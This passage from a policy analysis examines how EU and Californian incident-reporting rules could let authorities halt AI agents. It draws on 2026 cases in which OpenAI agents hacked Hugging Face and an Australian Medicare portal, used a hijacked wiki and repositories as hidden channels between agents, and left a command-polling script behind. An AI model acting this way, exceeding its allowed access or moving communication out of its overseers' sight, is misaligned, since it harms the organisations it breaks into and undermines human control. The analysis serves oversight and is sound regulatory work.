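| OpenAI's coding agent, running on OpenAI's model | AI Office, under Article 55 | Already applies |
| OpenAI's agent for ranking job applicants, running on OpenAI's model | AI Office, under Articles 55 and 73 | Article 55 already applies; Article 73 in practice from December 2027 |
| A start-up's agent for ranking job applicants, running on OpenAI's model | National authority from the start-up, under Article 73; AI Office from OpenAI if its model is involved, under Article 55 | Same dates as above |
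| OpenAI's agent serving as a safety component of a power grid | National authority, under Article 73; AI Office, under Article 55 | Same dates as above |

A company that only uses another company's agent remains under its national authority. Stopping one agent could therefore involve both the AI Office, acting against the provider, and a national authority, acting against the deployer. If a national authority suspects that the provider has broken the Act, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

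When the AI Office receives an Article 73 report, it has the same seven days as a national authority. It can order a withdrawal or recall, but must first notify the national authority for the market concerned. It must also send a company its preliminary findings before formally finding that the company has broken the Act. The Omnibus's preamble suggests that the AI Office can use ordinary market surveillance powers, including recall, without completing that process, which would matter in an emergency. A company that ignores an order can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

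### The first reports

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to both the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. This is a better result than in California, where the agency in charge said the same attack fell below its threshold.

OpenAI has also filed a report on another case. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the episode. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, though its leadership had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed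 the filing but would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki case. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the case fits none of the Code's deadlines well. Yet an authority deciding whether to intervene would want to know about warning signs such as agents setting up a hidden channel on someone else's website. In the OECD's terms the case was at least a hazard, but the Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm.

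By mid-September, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a third case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The case was a security incident named after RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the missing report does not prove that OpenAI broke the law.

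### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never released. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that these definitions leave a gap, because the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing.

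An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. This reading makes practical sense but fits the Act's wording badly, because placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to anyone.

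Another answer relies on companies' duty to assess risks before an incident occurs. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. A company could still reply that the duty covers only models it has placed on the market.

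Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. The Act's preamble also gives this warning some support. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the model is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights. A hacking evaluation might meet the first condition, but an agent that copies other people's data might fail the second.

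The July incident may be easier to bring under the Act than the next one, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was running alongside the prototype. If only an unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting. The question is likely to come up again. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

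### What the Commission has done with its powers

On 29 August, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, according to 虎嗅网. This was the Commission's first confirmed use of its new powers.

Regnier went further at a press briefing on 11 September, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

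The Commission has since asked more questions. In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sought information on security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews's reporting. (Anthropic's Claude had broken into three organisations during tests.)

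Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked the companies another round of questions in November, about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Both companies had replied by 24 November. Regnier declined to publish the number of incidents. The Commission still had to ask for the number, which suggests that incident reports had not given it a full picture.

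Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to use every available enforcement step, up to removing models from the market. They also want the EU to check companies' declarations about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had found no breach, imposed no fine and announced no order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

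## What divides the two views, and the evidence on each point

Some people want incident reports mainly to inform government, while others want them to reach an authority that can halt agents. The two groups disagree about whether a report can arrive in time to stop an agent, how serious an event must be before a company has to report it, whether companies are honest with a recipient that can punish them, and how much a halt order can stop.

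### Speed

California's deadlines run from the discovery of an incident, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the EU's run from when the company becomes aware of it. The due date therefore depends on what counts as becoming aware. OpenAI's awareness could be dated from at least three events: the security alert of 27 June, the discovery on 5 July that someone had taken administrator control of its software store, and the match with Hugging Face's stolen credentials on 20 July. The table gives the reporting deadline counted from each date, on the generous assumption that the event qualified.

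| Deadline | From 27 June | From 5 July | From 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury: 24 hours | 28 June | 6 July | 21 July |
| EU, critical infrastructure: 2 days | 29 June | 7 July | 22 July |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 2 July | 10 July | 25 July |
| California, other incidents; EU, other serious harm: 15 days | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |

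Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers on the afternoon of 11 July, according to OpenAI's chronology. Their last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A company using its full 15 days would therefore have reported, at best, during the attack. The shorter limits of 24 hours and two days would not have applied, because they cover threats to life and to critical infrastructure, and this incident was neither. Under the five-day limit, counting from 5 July, the AI Office would have received a report on 10 July. It would then have had about a day before the agents reached the production servers to understand something that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

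Shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't help much once an attack has begun. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The delay came from OpenAI misjudging what kind of event it was dealing with, not from paperwork, since it reported the software bug to its maker within a day of finding the takeover.

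Something similar happened in Australia, over a much longer period. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs.

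On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the breach happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

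Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it sent the email, and nine more inside the government. A legal deadline could have shortened only the 29-day wait. By September there was probably no agent left to stop, but the flaw in the portal was still open. An email in mid-August would have let Services Australia close it about a month sooner, so a report can help the victim even when it comes too late to stop the agent.

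Supporters of a halting authority can reply that although a break-in takes hours, the behaviour behind it may go on for months. If a regulator had heard in early June about the messages OpenAI's agents had left each other in May, it could have spent two weeks on the case and still ordered OpenAI to pause the tests before July. Existing deadlines are short enough to allow such an order, but OpenAI would have had to report an event that had not yet hurt anyone.

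### Threshold

Most of the events that can be learned from hurt nobody. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is similar to medicine in this respect, a law that requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage will collect very little of the evidence.

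The objection to a low threshold is that the recipient would get more reports than it could read. That risk depends on who has to file. A small office could read a report on each of the 80 or so losses of control that California's lawsuit cites. American aviation's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles far more, having taken in over two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. The risk is more serious for agents in public use, because millions of customers could complain about every wrong booking or deleted file.

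One answer is to separate the channels. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose three:

- **Mandatory reporting.** Organisations must report certain incidents.
- **Voluntary reporting.** Individuals and groups may report incidents that the mandate doesn't cover.
- **Citizen reporting.** Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they find.

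All three channels would share a standard set of information, and an independent agency would investigate significant cases. Dixon and Frase based this design on the failures of systems that rely on a single channel. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. The two main public databases of AI incidents depend on citizens submitting news stories and classify harm differently.

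The German wiki case supports the citizen channel because outside researchers discovered it. Aviation also provides some evidence that extra channels add information. In a study of wildlife collisions that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added detail to another 7%.

Vague reporting thresholds cause trouble whether they are set high or low. When American rules left it unclear which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. SB 53's test for deception is similarly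 open to dispute.

A report doesn't have to start a case against the company, but much of the resistance to a low reporting threshold comes from assuming that it does. Meeting the low bar that Arnold and Llerena propose could be enough to require a short report. An agent should be halted only if it is still acting or the company can't show that it has regained control, and only if the likely harm is worse than the harm from stopping it.

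The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already separates receiving reports from acting on them. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the agency responsible. OpenAI is planning a severity scale for its own staff, with a set response for each level. Both depend on the person who opens a report recognising when it is urgent. In the Medicare case, Services Australia took several days to recognise the urgency, partly because the email had arrived as a routine security tip.

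### Candour

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory systems, which are meant to hold companies to account. Agencies without regulatory power more often run voluntary systems, which are meant for learning. Few systems achieve both aims, because people are less willing to volunteer information when it could lead to a fine.

Aviation is the standard example of separating incident reporting from regulatory power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it assigned the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, also has no regulatory power, and Wei and Heim think this has made companies more willing to take part.

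A railway scheme modelled on ASRS, and also run by NASA, has been much less successful. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. Companies may therefore not report incidents even when the body receiving the reports poses no threat to them. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more forthcoming than railways, because they compete hard, already withhold technical information, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

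Much of the evidence that fear suppresses reporting is about individuals. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. A doctor who reports a mistake may risk their career, whereas an AI company has lawyers, a legal duty to report and a penalty for not reporting. The evidence on companies is more favorable to mandatory reporting. Manufacturers with a legal duty to report file an estimated 90% of the reports in the main database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even though the FDA can act against their products. After states began requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

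Neither figure shows how much the companies left out. Wei and Heim also warn that firms expecting a lawsuit may keep fewer records, which would leave their reports accurate but lacking detail.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 doesn't settle whether the power to halt agents discourages companies from reporting incidents. OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. The agency had no power to halt OpenAI's agents, so fear of a halt can't explain the delay, though fear of bad publicity might. In Europe, where the body that receives incident reports can seek a recall, OpenAI reported the wiki case even though the law may not have required it.

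California's response to OpenAI gives companies the clearest reason to be cautious about disclosing incidents. After OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the state's attorney general subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and then sued it (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Another company's lawyers might conclude that saying less is safer. But OpenAI may not have been able to keep its part quiet for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence.

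The argument that enforcement discourages reporting is stronger against fines than against pauses. A legislature could bar the use of voluntary near-miss reports in penalty cases and still let a regulator order a pause based on them. This would remove the legal reason to hide problems, but companies would still have a commercial one, because a pause costs money.

### Reach

Even after a prompt and honest report, an authority may issue an order that does not stop the agent. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was used by only a small number of OpenAI's staff, so a market withdrawal would not have stopped it. An authority would have needed the power to forbid OpenAI from running the prototype even internally.

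Recalling GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model in the same test, would have cut off its customers and left the prototype running.

Stopping the models was also only part of the clean-up. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents were using to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents had installed a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. A halt at OpenAI would have stopped the agents from sending new commands, but only Hugging Face could remove the script. An authority that orders a halt therefore also has to warn the victims, which requires a detailed report.

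Agents that run on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to suspend. An authority can tell a hosting site to remove the files and a known business to stop using them, but it cannot find every copy. Sharing information is more useful in these cases than a power to suspend. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn companies about software weaknesses that incidents reveal, and a company can fix a weakness even if nobody can recall the agent that exploits it.

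Even a halt that works can hurt people who depend on the agent. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July without interrupting any service to customers. Suspending a coding agent that thousands of businesses rely on would disrupt their work, and could do more harm if some of them used it to defend their own networks. A regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend an agent, and the power adds little if regulators are afraid to use it. Smaller measures would help, such as cutting an agent's internet access, requiring human approval for certain actions or restoring an earlier version. In 2023, California used both smaller measures and a suspension against a company whose AI systems drove cars.

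### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet in the city while the agency investigated, and Cruise complied.

On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

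Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and the company did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public driverless service, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

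Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that employees had meant for officials to learn about the dragging from the video. Connection problems probably interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive. But in a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had given the federal road safety regulator a false report that left out the dragging.

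The DMV imposed the suspension 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. That is no faster than the EU's timetable, and would have been too slow to help against the break-in at Hugging Face. The suspension was still worthwhile because the same software was driving other cars every day and could have repeated the mistake.

The Cruise case supports both sides on whether the power to suspend makes companies less candid. Cruise had a strong reason to play down the crash to the DMV, which could take its cars off the road. But the omission became one of the DMV's grounds for doing so, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Another company that saw this has reason either to tell its regulator everything or to keep any second agency from finding out. The omission was exposed because there was a second source and the DMV could demand the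 recording, which supports Arnold and Llerena's call for investigative powers alongside reporting duties.

The halt was simple because California did not allow driverless cars on public roads without a permit. The DMV therefore already knew who operated the fleet and on what conditions. It could suspend Cruise's permits without asking a court for an injunction, and Cruise could contest the decision afterwards. The DMV could also suspend some permits and not others. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, and had to satisfy the DMV that its cars were safe to get the suspended permits back.

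California has no equivalent permit for AI agents, and a general one would be hard to write. Cruise operated a few hundred cars on public streets, while one AI model may run as thousands of agents doing unrelated work for different customers. A permit would be more practical for a small number of hazardous activities, such as testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off. The developer knows about such a test in advance, and few outsiders depend on it. If OpenAI had needed a permit for ExploitGym, the permit could have required it to stop at the first sign that agents were reaching beyond the sandbox. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue would then have violated the permit's terms.
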